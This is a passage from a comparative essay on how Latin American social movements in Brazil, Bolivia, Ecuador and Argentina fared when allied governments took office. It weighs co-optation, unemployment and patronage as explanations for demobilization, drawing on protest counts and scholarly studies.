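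This explanation fits the figures fairly well. Settlements fell sharply in 2007 and occupations fell the year after. It also explains the surge of 2003, when the two-year rule was still in force but many people expected Lula to carry out land reform. It fits 2005 less well, because settlements nearly doubled that year while occupations declined, though many of the new settlements may have been in the Amazon.

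The main rival explanation is that better jobs and cash transfers left fewer people needing to take the risk of living in a camp. Unemployment in greater São Paulo had reached 19.3% in 1999 and fell in the 2000s, while the Bolsa Família programme paid cash to poor families. Araujo points out that unemployment fell least in São Paulo among the three metropolitan regions he compared, and that São Paulo state had 542 occupations between 2006 and 2012, against 188 in Minas Gerais and 60 in Rio Grande do Sul. This fits the explanation, but three states are too few to settle the matter. Occupations also need organizers as well as unemployed recruits. Araujo cites the anthropologist Lygia Sigaud, who noted that the sugar region of Pernambuco had unemployed workers from at least the 1960s, but occupations became common there only in the 1990s.

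Around 2004 the MST also changed its strategy and began to treat agribusiness, rather than idle large estates, as its main enemy. Stédile said occupations had suited the earlier fight against the estates. The movement's leaders explained the shift by saying that changes in capitalism had made large-scale land distribution impossible. Gerson Teixeira, a PT member who headed the Brazilian Association for Agrarian Reform, thought the MST was avoiding conflict with a PT government. If he is right, the new strategy was itself an effect of the alliance, and the two explanations cannot be fully separated.

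Araujo's remaining explanation, the loss of allies, is less convincing. The Catholic Church became less willing to support occupations, but its conservative turn began in the 1980s, before the large wave of occupations in the 1990s. Public support for the MST also fell, from 77% in 1997 to 46% in 2008, though some of that drop may have been a reaction to the occupations.

Occupations by indigenous groups and quilombolas, the descendants of communities founded by escaped slaves, rose from 5 in 2003 to 49 in 2012, according to figures Araujo took from DATALUTA. The comparison with landless movements is rough, but these groups protested under the same governments and in the same economy, so rural protest was still possible in those years for groups with a different claim to land. DATALUTA includes indigenous occupations in its totals, so occupations by landless movements probably fell somewhat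 more steeply than the table suggests.

### Evidence against demobilization

Pahnke (2020), in *Social Movement Consolidation and Strategic Shifts*, argues that the MST used the PT years to repair its own weaknesses, drawing on better access to education, support for small farmers and government purchases of their food to train leaders and strengthen its organization. He also reports that occupations fell by 66% between 2004 and 2016. The movement's leaders called their strategy "the accumulation of forces", which described a retreat as preparation. But attendance at its national congresses grew from about 11,000 delegates in 2000 to about 14,000 in 2014. The growth may have come mainly from families who already had land, since the camps were shrinking.

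Activists inside the government also won things their movements wanted. Union leaders who became labour ministers promoted increases in the minimum wage, and housing activists in the new Ministry of Cities advanced several long-standing demands. *Lulism and the institutionalization of social movements in Brazil* examined Pronat, a rural development programme in which officials shared decisions with local organizations. The study found that the movements had turned their demands into policy and strengthened some local groups, but had lost much of their ability to criticize the government and mobilize for structural reform. The movements' members may have knowingly accepted this trade-off, but the study interviewed officials, consultants, researchers and organization staff, who could not speak for them.

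Strikes are the strongest evidence that the CUT's base did not simply demobilize. The unions' research institute, DIEESE, counted roughly 300 strikes a year between 2002 and 2007, more than 500 in 2009 and more than 2,000 in 2013. According to Gómez Bruera, CUT unions of bank workers and public employees struck every year, even though the federation's leaders tried to prevent a bank strike in the election year of 2004. Low unemployment made strikes safer and more likely to succeed, so the increase is weak evidence of whether the CUT was independent of the government. But it shows that many workers, including those in unions outside the CUT, were willing to strike.

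### From June 2013 to Lula's return

In June 2013 a small group that campaigned for free public transport called protests against a rise in São Paulo's bus fares. After police attacked the marchers, the protests spread across the country and took up corruption, health care and education. Neither the CUT nor the MST had started them, and some demonstrators drove out people carrying PT flags. The union federations held their own national day of action in July, which drew far fewer people.

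Natalucci and Ferrero (2021), in *Repensando la nueva dinámica sociopolítica en Argentina y Brasil, 2011-2016*, blame the demobilization on a deliberate PT strategy of discouraging street protest in favour of participation inside the state, whereas the Kirchner governments in Argentina kept their allies mobilized. Using a single São Paulo newspaper, they counted 1,113 protests in Brazil between 2011 and 2015, peaking at 445 in 2013. They give the same figure for Argentina in 2013, which may be an error. In their view, the strategy worked while the government was popular and failed when large anti-corruption protests began in 2015. By then Rousseff had also adopted economic policies that hurt her supporters, and she faced a Congress split among many parties, whose members had little reason to stay loyal.

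The Senate removed Rousseff from office in August 2016. The CUT and the MST had marched in her defence, but the crowds calling for her removal were larger. A weak base may therefore have hurt the PT, though bigger marches probably would not have changed the votes of a hostile Congress.

After Rousseff's removal, the CUT became willing to confront the government again sooner than the MST did. In April 2017 the CUT and other federations held a general strike against President Michel Temer's pension and labour reforms. Land occupations did not recover in 2016. The introduction to DATALUTA's report attributes the retreat to rural violence and a hostile government after Rousseff's removal, but occupations had been low since 2010. Temer's government created no settlements in 2017, so families still had little to gain from joining a camp.

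Lula returned to the presidency in January 2023, re-created the Ministry of Agrarian Development, which Temer had closed, and made Marinho labour minister again. Within two months the MST had occupied eucalyptus plantations in Bahia belonging to the pulp company Suzano, and in April it occupied land owned by the state-owned agricultural research company. Ministers publicly criticized the occupations. Opponents of the MST in Congress opened an inquiry into the movement, which ended that September without a vote on its report. MST leaders have since complained repeatedly that the government is settling families too slowly, but they have continued to support Lula.

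## Bolivian and Ecuadorian movements under Morales and Correa

Unlike Brazil's movements, which had an ally in the presidency, Bolivia's had built the ruling party. In the 1990s peasant unions created what became the Movimiento al Socialismo (Movement toward Socialism, MAS) as their "political instrument". Its leader, Evo Morales, rose through the coca growers' federations of the Chapare region and won the presidency in December 2005, after protests had forced out two presidents in two years. Ecuador's indigenous confederation, CONAIE, had also helped bring down two presidents, in 1997 and 2000, but it then joined a government and came out weakened. The left-wing economist Rafael Correa took office in January 2007 and governed without CONAIE for ten years.

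Both presidents replaced the constitution and spent oil or gas revenue on social programmes, so those policies alone cannot explain why the movements fared differently. The movements also started from different positions, as Morales took office at the height of a wave of protest and Correa when CONAIE was in crisis.

### Quotas, the Unity Pact and CONALCAM

In much of rural Bolivia, unions chose MAS candidates in their own assemblies. The party had weaker roots in the cities, where it offered places on its candidate lists to allied organizations and sympathetic professionals. Once in office, it also gave each organization a quota of government jobs, known as *pegas*. McNelly (2020) reports in *The Incorporation of Social Organizations under the MAS in Bolivia* that ten of the sixteen ministers in the first cabinet came from organizations such as the main union federation (COB), the domestic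 workers' union and the neighbourhood federation of El Alto, the poor city above La Paz. By 2013 only four ministers did, and most of the rest were economists, lawyers and professors.

Many other activists became mid-level officials. McNelly cites a study in which 37% of the officials sampled in three government departments came from social organizations. He also cites figures that put the state's staff at 38,000 in 2001 and more than 297,000 in 2013. The increase is so large that the two counts may not cover the same kinds of employees.

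These jobs were partly a bribe from above, and many activists had expected them. "Now it's our turn" was a common phrase in the movements. But McNelly argues that the quotas made a post in a union or neighbourhood council a step towards a political career, so leaders focused more on the party and less on their members. He spent 17 months with Bolivian movements in 2016 and 2017 and heard this complaint even from people who supported the MAS. He gives no membership or attendance figures, so his description of the organizations as "empty shells" rests on what participants told him.

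The Unity Pact was an alliance of peasant, indigenous, settler and landless organizations that campaigned for an assembly to rewrite the constitution. It wanted indigenous and peasant peoples to have direct representation in the state and organizations to have a veto over unpopular policies. The 2006 law on the assembly did not let organizations take part in their own right, so they had to ally with the MAS, which won 137 of the 255 seats. In January 2007 the government set up a committee of twelve to speed up negotiations, and only half its members came from the Pact. Isaac Ávalos, leader of the peasant confederation CSUTCB, complained that the committee wanted to impose things his organization disagreed with.

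The same month, the government created the National Coordinator for Change (CONALCAM). Officially, organizations would use it to present demands and agree on laws. Its tasks also included disciplining leaders who caused division and coordinating action in defence of Morales. In September 2008, during a violent autonomy campaign by eastern lowland elites, attackers killed peasant activists at Porvenir, in the department of Pando. CONALCAM then sent the movements to press Congress to approve a constitutional text that the vice-president had negotiated privately with the opposition. Voters approved the constitution in January 2009, with 61% in favour.

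Bolivia's base had not demobilized by then. Its members marched in very large numbers, but mostly to defend the government. They had good reasons, since the threat from the lowlands was real and the government had met two of their main demands, the new constitution and greater state control of natural gas. McNelly notes that the 2006 gas "nationalization" took no property from the foreign companies but still deprived the more radical activists of their best rallying cry.

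### The road through TIPNIS

The movements could still stop a policy they disliked. In December 2010 the government removed the fuel subsidy, and transport fuel prices rose 73% to 99% almost immediately. Neighbourhood councils, the COB and transport unions protested, and Morales restored the subsidy six days later.

The next conflict, over a planned highway, split the movements. The government wanted to build it through TIPNIS, an indigenous territory and national park between the coca-growing Chapare and the Amazon lowlands. Lowland groups had won legal recognition of the territory by marching to La Paz in 1990, before the MAS existed. *Revolution against "progress"* (Webber 2012) describes their second march, a 600-kilometre journey that began on 15 August 2011 with support from some highland groups and later from urban unions. Police attacked the marchers on 25 September, and the defence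 minister resigned in protest. When the marchers reached La Paz after 65 days, the government gave way, and a law protecting the park followed that October. By then Morales's approval in four major cities had fallen to an average of 35%, from a national peak of 70% in January 2010.

The coca growers and highland settlers who formed the core of the MAS supported the road, and the leader of the CSUTCB called the marchers "savages". The two sides' interests in the land conflicted, because the 1990 march had also won a boundary that farmers and loggers could not settle beyond. They might well have fought over the road even if no movement leader had held office. But the growers' and settlers' ties to the government meant that their side controlled the police and the state budget.

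The Unity Pact shrank from eleven main member organizations before the dispute to three at its assembly in November 2011. The lowland indigenous confederation CIDOB, which led the march, was among those that broke with the government. The MAS then demanded new elections in CIDOB, and the organization split in two. In the highland confederation CONAMAQ, a group of MAS supporters expelled the leadership from its La Paz offices with police help. McNelly found that by November 2019 the peasant confederation, the El Alto neighbourhood federation and the coca growers' association of La Paz each had two rival versions as well. A 2017 law reversed the marchers' victory by removing the park's protection and allowing the road.

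Opposition parties were also involved in these splits. *Party-Base Linkages and Contestatory Mobilization in Bolivia's El Alto* (Brown 2020) draws on interviews with 35 people in the city in 2017. The neighbourhood federation there covers about 800 local zones and, under its statute, serves no political party. In 2010 it elected a president, Fanny Nina, who criticized the MAS, but colleagues on its executive removed her. Her successor later took a government post under a MAS politician. In 2016, after the right-wing party Unidad Nacional won the mayor's office, the federation held two rival congresses. The MAS recognized one leadership and the mayor recognized the other. A leader on the MAS side explained why his organization could not hold a large protest: "If you go against the party, the government doesn't help you."

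### From Morales's fall to the 2025 election

Morales ran for a fourth term in October 2019, although voters had narrowly rejected changing the term limit in a 2016 referendum. His opponents alleged fraud and protested for three weeks, and police units mutinied. On 10 November the head of the COB and then the commander of the armed forces suggested that he resign, and he did that day. The organizations that had helped to build his party had failed to keep him in office. Many of their members protested afterwards, and security forces killed about twenty people at Sacaba, near Cochabamba, and Senkata, in El Alto.

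The base proved stronger once the MAS was out of office. The interim government of Jeanine Áñez postponed the new election several times, and in August 2020 the COB and the Unity Pact blocked roads across the country for almost two weeks, until a new law fixed the vote for 18 October. Luis Arce, a former economy minister, won it for the MAS with 55%. The movements' ability to mobilize after their ally lost office suggests that many local groups had survived 14 years of MAS government. But the organizations had less control over the party. The Unity Pact had proposed David Choquehuanca, a former foreign minister, for president. Morales, in exile in Argentina, chose Arce instead and made Choquehuanca Arce's running mate.

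Arce and Morales then fought over the party's candidacy for 2025. Most of the allied organizations split between them, and a congress of the peasant confederation in August 2023 ended in brawls and left it with two leaderships. The courts ruled against another term for Morales and recognized an ally of Arce as party leader. Meanwhile gas revenue fell, dollars and fuel ran short, and prices rose by more than 20% in a year. In the election of August 2025 the MAS candidate, Eduardo del Castillo, won about 3% of the vote, and Andrónico Rodríguez, a young coca growers' leader running for another party, won about 8%. Almost a fifth of voters spoiled their ballots, as Morales had urged. Rodrigo Paz, a centrist senator, won the runoff that October.

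The economic crisis would probably have defeated any incumbent, but it is a weaker explanation for the MAS's fall from 55% to 3%. Much of that fall was due to the split, since Morales's supporters no longer regarded the MAS as their party. The quotas probably made the split worse, because each faction leader had posts to offer and many organizations already had a rival leadership that a faction could recognize.

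### CONAIE's months in government, 2003

CONAIE founded its own party, Pachakutik, in the mid-1990s. In January 2000, CONAIE and a group of army officers overthrew President Jamil Mahuad and shared national power for three hours. One of those officers, Lucio Gutiérrez, ran for president in 2002. Cultural Survival reports that CONAIE and Pachakutik supported him because they thought their preferred candidate, the indigenous mayor Auki Tituaña, was unlikely to win.

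Gutiérrez took office on 15 January 2003. Pachakutik received several ministries, including the foreign ministry for Nina Pacari and agriculture for Luis Macas, a former president of CONAIE. The government's first economic measures included a 39% increase in fuel prices, and bus fares rose by 25% as a result. Saavedra, in *Ecuador*, reports that indigenous organizations criticized these measures. The measures resembled policies the organizations had fought for years, but now their own ministers were in the cabinet.

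Pachakutik's base withdrew its support before the movement's ministers left the government. According to Minkner-Bünjer's *120 Tage Regierung Lucio Gutiérrez*, Ecuarunari, the highland organization within CONAIE, stopped supporting Pachakutik in late April, perhaps only temporarily. LatinNews' *ECUADOR* (2003) reported that in July Gutiérrez threatened to dismiss any official who criticized the government in public. Pachakutik's leaders disagreed about whether to stay, and some argued that leaving would confirm the view that the movement was unfit to govern. Pachakutik's deputies then helped defeat a civil service reform, and on 7 or 8 August, depending on the account, Gutiérrez demanded the resignations of Pachakutik's ministers, ending an alliance that had lasted less than seven months.

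CONAIE was divided before it entered government. In 2002 its former president Antonio Vargas ran for president against the candidate it supported, and the split weakened Pachakutik's position in negotiations with Gutiérrez. As president, Gutiérrez was able to widen the division. He directed funds to indigenous communities in the Amazon, and in 2004 he made Vargas his social welfare minister. A national protest that CONAIE called in June 2004 drew little support. Two months later a US embassy cable, published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, still described the indigenous movement as the only force in Ecuador with a proven ability to mobilize. That description fit the movement's record up to 2000, but most of the people who drove Gutiérrez from office in April 2005 were residents of Quito, and CONAIE played a minor part.

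CONAIE recovered some of its ability to mobilize, and in March 2006 it blocked highways for days to protest a free trade agreement with the United States. Its voters did not return as quickly, and Macas won about 2% of the vote in that October's presidential election.

### Correa's government without CONAIE

Correa had adopted much of CONAIE's programme, including its call for a new constitution and its opposition to the trade agreement. The 2008 constitution declared Ecuador a plurinational state, but Correa offered CONAIE no role in carrying out the programme. Rossi and Silva (2017), in *Reshaping the Political Arena in Latin America*, explain that his party had no roots in popular organizations and competed with the main ones, so it used public policy to reach citizens individually, as voters. In 2007 Correa doubled the monthly cash payment to poor families from $15 to $30, and by 2013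 it had reached $50. The money came directly from the state, and no union or indigenous council could claim credit for it.

Correa took the state bodies for bilingual education and indigenous development out of the indigenous organizations' control, and the organizations lost jobs and influence in the villages as a result. His government also sponsored rival organizations. Rossi and Silva describe how demonstrations and counter-demonstrations by these groups and the independent movements became a ritual.

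CONAIE held protest marches over water and mining in 2009, 2010 and 2012. Prosecutors responded by charging indigenous leaders with terrorism and sabotage for blocking roads, and in 2011 CONAIE claimed that almost 200 people faced such charges. A 2013 decree allowed the government to dissolve associations that strayed from their registered purposes or interfered in public policy. Officials used it to close the environmental group Fundación Pachamama that December, and dissolved the largest teachers' union in 2016.

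Comparing Ecuador with Bolivia doesn't isolate the effect of movement leaders entering government. CONAIE's leaders stayed in the movement because Correa did not want them in his government, but CONAIE also faced prosecutions and government-backed rivals. Bolivia's government used police and rival organizations too, mainly against groups that had broken with it.

### The strikes of 2019, 2022 and 2025

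CONAIE regained its strength after Correa left office in 2017. His successor, Lenín Moreno, replaced the decree on associations and let the confederation keep the headquarters from which Correa had tried to evict it. In October 2019 Moreno ended fuel subsidies. Transport unions struck first but soon settled, and CONAIE then led tens of thousands of people into Quito. The government temporarily moved to Guayaquil and withdrew the measure after eleven days of protest. In their study of indigenous mobilization from Gutiérrez to Moreno, Lúcar Oba and Romero Miraval emphasize that national politics gives the movement reasons to use its organizational resources. On this view, much of the base had survived the Correa years and needed a strong enough cause to mobilize.

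In June 2022 CONAIE struck for 18 days against President Guillermo Lasso and won a cut of 15 cents a gallon in fuel prices, less than it had demanded. In September 2025 President Daniel Noboa ended the diesel subsidy, which raised the price from $1.80 to $2.80 a gallon. CONAIE responded with a month-long strike, which was strongest in the northern province of Imbabura, and called it off on 22 October without getting the subsidy back.

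These strikes show that CONAIE's base could recover from a short spell in government and a long period of hostility, though its power to win concessions declined from one strike to the next. However, Pachakutik's share of the presidential vote fell from about 19% in 2021, when its candidate finished third, to about 5% in 2025, when its candidate was Leonidas Iza, who had led the 2022 strike.

### Absorption or bargaining power

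Scholars disagree about whether the Bolivian movements gained or lost power under Morales. Webber argues that they lost it. In his account, Bolivia had a real chance of revolution between 2000 and 2005, but elections diverted it, and the MAS then protected the interests of large landowners and foreign companies. His later article, *Evo Morales, transformismo, and the consolidation of agrarian capitalism in Bolivia* (2017), takes the term *transformismo* from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, and it means absorbing a challenge by co-opting its leaders. Federico Fuentes, a socialist journalist who replied to Webber in *Debate on Bolivia* (2011), held that the movements had made their gains because they chose to move from resistance to power. Webber acknowledges that the movements lacked a party capable of leading a revolution, so the revolution he compares the Morales government with may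 never have been possible.

Rossi and Silva call the years of left-wing government a "second incorporation". In the first, in the mid-twentieth century, Latin American states recognized and regulated labour unions. In the second, they responded to a wider range of groups, such as indigenous peoples, landless peasants and the unemployed. Rossi and Silva class Bolivia as incorporation mainly from below, through a party that the movements had created, and Ecuador as incorporation from above. In *Reorganizing Popular Sector Incorporation* (2017), Silva also argues that these governments dealt with each group differently. In one common pattern, the government announces a policy, the affected organizations protest, the two sides negotiate, and the government keeps the resulting agreement.

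The repeal of the 2010 fuel price increase and the 10% minimum wage rise that the COB won in 2011 fit this pattern well. Later cases fit it less well. The government reversed its promise on TIPNIS, and in 2016 it closed a state textile firm despite national strikes of 24, 48 and 72 hours. Protest continued, and McNelly cites about 500 social conflicts a year in Morales's first years and about 900 in 2011. He concludes that the movements could put forward their own policies until about 2010, but afterwards could only try to block the government's. Brown found even that ability weakened in El Alto, where divided organizations depended on party money.

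Part of the dispute comes from the definition of incorporation. Rossi and Silva count a group as incorporated when the state recognizes and acts on its interests, even if its organizations have no part in the decision. By that definition, Ecuador's poor could be incorporated while Correa prosecuted CONAIE's leaders. Webber asks whether organizations can act against the government. A movement may gain by one standard and lose by the other in the same year, as Bolivia's peasant unions arguably did when they won a constitution but gave up their freedom to oppose the party that wrote it.

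*The Latin American Left's Shifting Tides* argues that the region's earlier labour movements could halt production in industries that elites depended on, while the urban poor who brought the new left to power could not. Once their protests had won the first reforms, the urban poor had little leverage left, and welfare and patronage made them dependent on the state. If this structural explanation is right, Bolivia's movements might have weakened even if none of their leaders had taken office. But CONAIE forced Ecuador's government to retreat in 2019 by blocking highways and filling the capital, though few of its members work in such industries. Bolivian peasants had done much the same before 2005, and did so again in August 2020, when the MAS was out of office.

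## Argentina's unemployed workers' movements under the Kirchners

Argentina's piqueteros were organizations of unemployed workers who blocked roads in protest. Unlike Bolivia's peasant unions, they had no party of their own, and unlike Brazil's landless movement, they had no long alliance with one. They found an ally in Néstor Kirchner, a little-known Peronist provincial governor who became president in May 2003 after winning only 22% of the vote and needed supporters. Within a few years, several piquetero leaders held government posts. Unemployment also fell by more than half between 2002 and 2010. Both are plausible causes of the movements' demobilization.

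### Roadblocks and work plans

In the 1990s the government sold the national oil company, and towns that had depended on it lost many jobs. In June 1996 residents of Cutral Có and Plaza Huincul, two oil towns in Patagonia, blocked the roads. *Repertorios insurgentes en Argentina contemporánea* reports that about 20,000 people turned out, enough to make federal troops retreat. The protesters refused to deal with local politicians and demanded to see the provincial governor, who signed an agreement granting everything they asked for.

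Unemployed people have no labour to withhold in a strike, but they can block roads to trucks and commuters, which forces the government to send in the police or offer concessions. Mason-Deese (2020), in *From the picket to the women's strike*, describes the roadblock as a tactic taken from the labour movement, whose pickets close workplaces. The tactic spread to the poor suburbs of Buenos Aires, and Weipert-Fenner and Wolff (2016), in *Unemployed Movements in the Global South*, think the resulting wave of protest was probably the strongest mobilization of unemployed workers on record anywhere.

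Officials usually offered food and places on work-relief programmes, known as *planes*, which paid a small monthly sum for part-time community work. Perez (2018), in *Institutional Strengthening in a Receding Movement*, explains how this aid helped the movement grow. An organization that won places by blocking a road gave part of what it had won to participants and used the rest to run services in neighbourhoods the state had neglected. Neighbours who needed a place then joined, and the next roadblock was larger. Officials benefited too, since the organizations did much of the work of running the programmes.

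The number of *planes* grew from about 140,000 in 1997 to 1.3 million in October 2002, after the economy collapsed. Lapegna writes in *Popular Demobilization, Agribusiness Mobilization, and the Agrarian Boom in Post-Neoliberal Argentina* that piquetero organizations controlled more than 2.3 million of them in 2003. That figure is probably the national total, because municipalities enrolled most recipients.

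### Leaders in office

Kirchner's predecessors had responded to the roadblocks with both concessions and force. More than ten people died in piquetero demonstrations between 1997 and 2002, including two activists whom police murdered in the Buenos Aires suburb of Avellaneda in June 2002. Kirchner tolerated roadblocks and met the leaders. Like them, he blamed the country's problems on the privatizations of the 1990s. Julio, a peasant leader whom Lapegna interviewed, explained the president's motives by saying that "he needed support from somewhere."

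The organizations disagreed about how closely to align themselves with Kirchner. In *Comparación del Proceso de Desmovilización de los “Movimientos de los Sin”*, Dong (2024) distinguishes groups that accepted him as their leader, such as the Movimiento Evita, from Barrios de Pie ("Neighbourhoods on Their Feet"), which supported him but wanted its own electoral organization. Others refused to join his coalition.

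Luis D'Elía led the Land and Housing Federation (FTV), the largest piquetero organization, and had organized land occupations on the edge of Buenos Aires. He became the national undersecretary in charge of land for social housing. He argued that being in government let the FTV gather information and contact local groups across the country. He lost the post in November 2006, after publicly defending Iran over the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, but the FTV stayed loyal to Kirchner.

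Emilio Pérsico, the leader of the Movimiento Evita, took a post in the Buenos Aires provincial government in 2005. He later became national undersecretary for rural development and family agriculture, which puzzled peasant activists because he had organized in city neighbourhoods. The Movimiento Evita became one of the main allies of Kirchner's wife and successor, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, and in 2012 it joined a network of groups loyal to her.

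Jorge Ceballos of Barrios de Pie held a senior position in the Ministry of Social Development. After about five years as an ally, his organization left the government around the end of 2008 and returned to opposition with its own small party. It could still bring people into the streets afterwards, so holding office had not destroyed its base.

The allied organizations still protested at times. In March 2005 they blocked petrol stations in support of Kirchner's boycott of Shell, which had raised its prices. That November they joined large demonstrations against a free trade agreement with the United States. In 2008 the government raised the export tax on soybeans from 35% to 44%, and farmers responded with the piqueteros' own tactic, blocking roads across the country from March to July. The allied organizations marched in Buenos Aires in support of the government.

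### The groups that refused

Dong reports that allied organizations received better treatment in new programmes for housing and small businesses. Opponents faced criminal charges, and courts held several activists in pre-trial detention after protests against the International Monetary Fund or the occupation of an oil company's premises.

Perez found a less sharp division. He spent about three and a half years, on and off, with eleven organizations in Buenos Aires and the northern city of San Salvador de Jujuy. Groups opposed to the Kirchners got less public money than allied groups, but still a substantial amount, because officials wanted to avoid conflict and needed somebody to run the programmes.

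A researcher's field note describes a leaders' meeting in July 2014 at one of the largest antigovernment groups. The leaders spent most of the meeting discussing a tax of 73 pesos a month on members who received 1,000. They also discussed their "frenemies" in the administration. The head of a rival organization close to the government had already helped them obtain land for houses and was now helping them get a licence for a community radio station. One leader explained that in a year and a half this man might be throwing rocks alongside them.

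Valentina, an activist in an antigovernment organization, told Perez that everyone used to block the road if one member went unpaid, but that now she went to the official, filled in the forms and left. Her group had not allied with the government, but it had less need for its members to protest in the street. In this case, regular dealings with the state reduced protest even though no leader had taken a government post.

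Membership fell among both the government's opponents and its allies. Simón's group was among the first to oppose Kirchner, and he remembered filling twenty buses with people whose names he did not know. Belén's group was among the government's most reliable allies. Both said that the members who remained were more committed than the crowds of 2002. Perez takes this as evidence that organizations grew stronger in some respects while the movement shrank, and he notes that the organizations also gained skills and property. However, long-time members may be biased in favor of those who stayed with them.

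### Roadblocks and unemployment

Lapegna made the most direct count of the movement's own protests, recording every protest reported in the Tuesday and Friday editions of the newspaper *Clarín* from 2003 to 2006. Because the sample covers only two editions a week, the real numbers were higher.

| Year | Protests by the unemployed | All protests | Share by the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 74 | 141 | 52.5% |
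| 2004 | 114 | 262 | 43.5% |
| 2005 | 74 | 287 | 25.8% |
| 2006 | 22 | 229 | 9.6% |

Counts of roadblocks cover a longer period but include roadblocks by any group. Nicolás Iñigo Carrera and María Celia Cotarelo counted 1,684 protests with roadblocks between 1999 and 2001. In the count by Nueva Mayoría, a Buenos Aires think tank, roadblocks peaked in 2002 and fell until 2007. MercoPress' *Buenos Aires "picket-city"* (2009) gives Nueva Mayoría's totals as 4,451 during Néstor Kirchner's presidency, about 1,000 a year, and 7,658 in the first 23 months of his wife's, about 4,000 a year.

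The piqueteros' share of those totals fell sharply as people with jobs took up the tactic. According to Perez, piqueteros carried out about four in five roadblocks between 1997 and 2004, one in five in 2006 and 2007, and fewer than one in a hundred in 2008, when the farmers accounted for much of the increase. A second think tank, Diagnóstico Político, attributed an average of 16% of roadblocks to them between 2009 and 2015. Its figures for 2013, reported in Notife's *Por los cortes de luz, diciembre marcó un récord de piquetes*, were 789 by piqueteros and other social organizations, 1,192 by middle-class residents and 1,429 by state employees.

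Unemployment fell from 19.7% in 2002 to 11.6% in 2005 and 7.9% in 2010. *Grievances matter*, a thesis on the movement's decline between 2003 and 2007, stresses this fall, which is the strongest alternative to any explanation based on government posts. People who had joined an organization to get a work-relief place left when they found better-paid work. This would explain why groups hostile to the government shrank as well as allied ones, and why roadblocks were already declining before any piquetero leader had a senior post.

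Unemployment explains the timing of the later protests less well. In Lapegna's sample, protests by the unemployed rose by half in 2004, when jobs were already returning, and then fell by four-fifths in two years. The fall began in 2005, the year when, according to Dong, piquetero leaders began entering national, provincial and municipal government. Unemployment was still above 11% that year, so many people still had a grievance. But by then the middle class, encouraged by a hostile press, had also turned against the roadblocks, and organizations had quarrelled over whether to support Kirchner.

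Most likely, economic recovery drew away many members, while the alliance with the government changed what the remaining members of allied groups did. Nobody has published separate yearly protest counts for allied and hostile organizations, which would be needed to measure the two effects.

### Incorporation and dual pressure

In *The Poor's Struggle for Political Incorporation*, Federico Rossi, a co-author of the regional study of incorporation, sees the piqueteros' entry into the state as largely what they had been fighting for. His account starts in the 1940s, when Juan Perón's government brought workers into politics through their unions. The reforms of the 1990s undid much of that by destroying the jobs that union membership depended on. The piqueteros then struggled to bring the poor back in through their neighbourhoods, since many no longer had a workplace. They wanted the state to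 be present in their lives as more than a police force.

On Rossi's account, a fall in roadblocks can be a sign of success. His approach also explains why so many organizations that disliked Kirchner still wanted to administer his programmes, which the idea that leaders were bought does not. But the unemployed had also demanded jobs, and Kaese and Jonas Wolff found in *Piqueteros after the hype* that various organizations survived until 2015 by concentrating on neighbourhood work while largely dropping that demand.

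Lapegna studied the position of local leaders. In 2003, herbicides sprayed on genetically modified crops drifted onto families in Monte Azul, a rural settlement in the northern province of Formosa, and the Peasant Movement of Formosa protested. In 2009 the same thing happened there and in a nearby settlement, but nobody protested. The national governments between those dates were friendlier to protest than earlier ones, so a lack of opportunity to protest cannot explain the change.

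In *Social Movements and Patronage Politics*, Lapegna attributes the demobilization to what he calls dual pressure. Pressure from below came from the members. In a province where the governor's network controlled most public jobs and benefits, poor people joined the movement partly to defend their rights and partly to get by. They expected their leaders to bring back resources, so the leaders had to find a patron. Pressure from above came from these patrons, the FTV and the national government, which expected support in return. The national government was also allied with the governor, so a protest against him embarrassed the leaders' own sponsors.

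The resources mattered a great deal to the people who got them. Through the FTV, a peasant activist named Estela and eleven others obtained jobs in the Ministry of Social Development. They gave 40% of their wages to the movement, and the governor could not dismiss them. When Estela tried to recruit a relative who was over forty and unemployed, he asked if she was nuts to think he would oppose the governor. But she also complained that any criticism of the ministry got her labeled as opposition, and that she was pressured to campaign for a faction led by the minister.

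Her colleague Hugo took a job in Buenos Aires working on land issues. He said that during the 2008 conflict with the farmers, the movement was so busy supporting the government in the capital that it neglected its affairs at home. By 2013 he thought the Kirchners had neutralized the movement because "they took our claims and made them theirs."

*Popular movements and patronage politics* (Lapegna 2012) contrasts this process with co-optation and with the drift to oligarchy that Michels described, since both explanations focus on leaders. In Formosa the leaders knew the risks, but their members' needs helped push them into the alliance. The account is based on one movement in an unusually authoritarian province. It probably applies less well to groups in greater Buenos Aires, which could play a mayor, a governor and a minister off against one another.

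### Cooperatives and the return to office

In 2009 Cristina Fernández de Kirchner's government launched Argentina Trabaja ("Argentina Works"), which paid members of new cooperatives to do local public works. Mayors controlled many of the places in the program, and that November organizations outside the governing coalition camped in central Buenos Aires to demand a share. In 2011 the Movimiento Evita joined with an organization of waste pickers and other groups to found the CTEP, a union for people who make their own living in cooperatives, on the street or in small workshops.

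The cooperatives gave the organizations something to bargain over when the Kirchners lost power. Mauricio Macri, a conservative, became president in December 2015, and a year later Congress passed a social emergency law that provided a wage supplement for cooperative workers. El Cronista's *Dónde serán hoy los cortes de tránsito de docentes y organizaciones sociales* describes the CTEP and Barrios de Pie blocking avenues and bridges to make the government apply it. A former ally of the Kirchners was protesting alongside a group that had left them years earlier. This suggests that much of the allied base had held back from protest rather than disappeared, though a hostile president also gave people new reasons to march.

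In Jujuy, the Tupac Amaru organization built thousands of houses with federal money. Its leader, Milagro Sala, was an ally of the Kirchners and an enemy of the new provincial governor. Police arrested her in January 2016, and the organization shrank after it lost the housing money.

Movement leaders returned to office under Alberto Fernández, a Peronist who was president from December 2019 to December 2023. Pérsico became secretary for the social economy and ran Potenciar Trabajo, a work programme with more than a million participants in which his own organization managed places for its members. Daniel Menéndez of Barrios de Pie and Fernando Navarro of the Movimiento Evita also took senior posts. In June 2022 Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, by then vice-president, said that the state should stop handing social policy over to the movements.

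Protests continued. Diagnóstico Político counted 929 roadblocks that month, the most since its records began in 2009, according to La Voz de San Justo's *Con más de 900 cortes en el país*. Left-wing organizations outside the government led many of them, and truck drivers set up others. The best known of these organizations was the Polo Obrero, the unemployed wing of a Trotskyist party, which had refused to join any Peronist government. El Cronista's *Piquetazo nacional* reports that its leader, Eduardo Belliboni, announced a national day of roadblocks to demand more work-relief places and more food for community kitchens. As in South Africa, organizations outside the alliance took up protests that the allied ones no longer led.

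### Milei and the organizations' role in welfare

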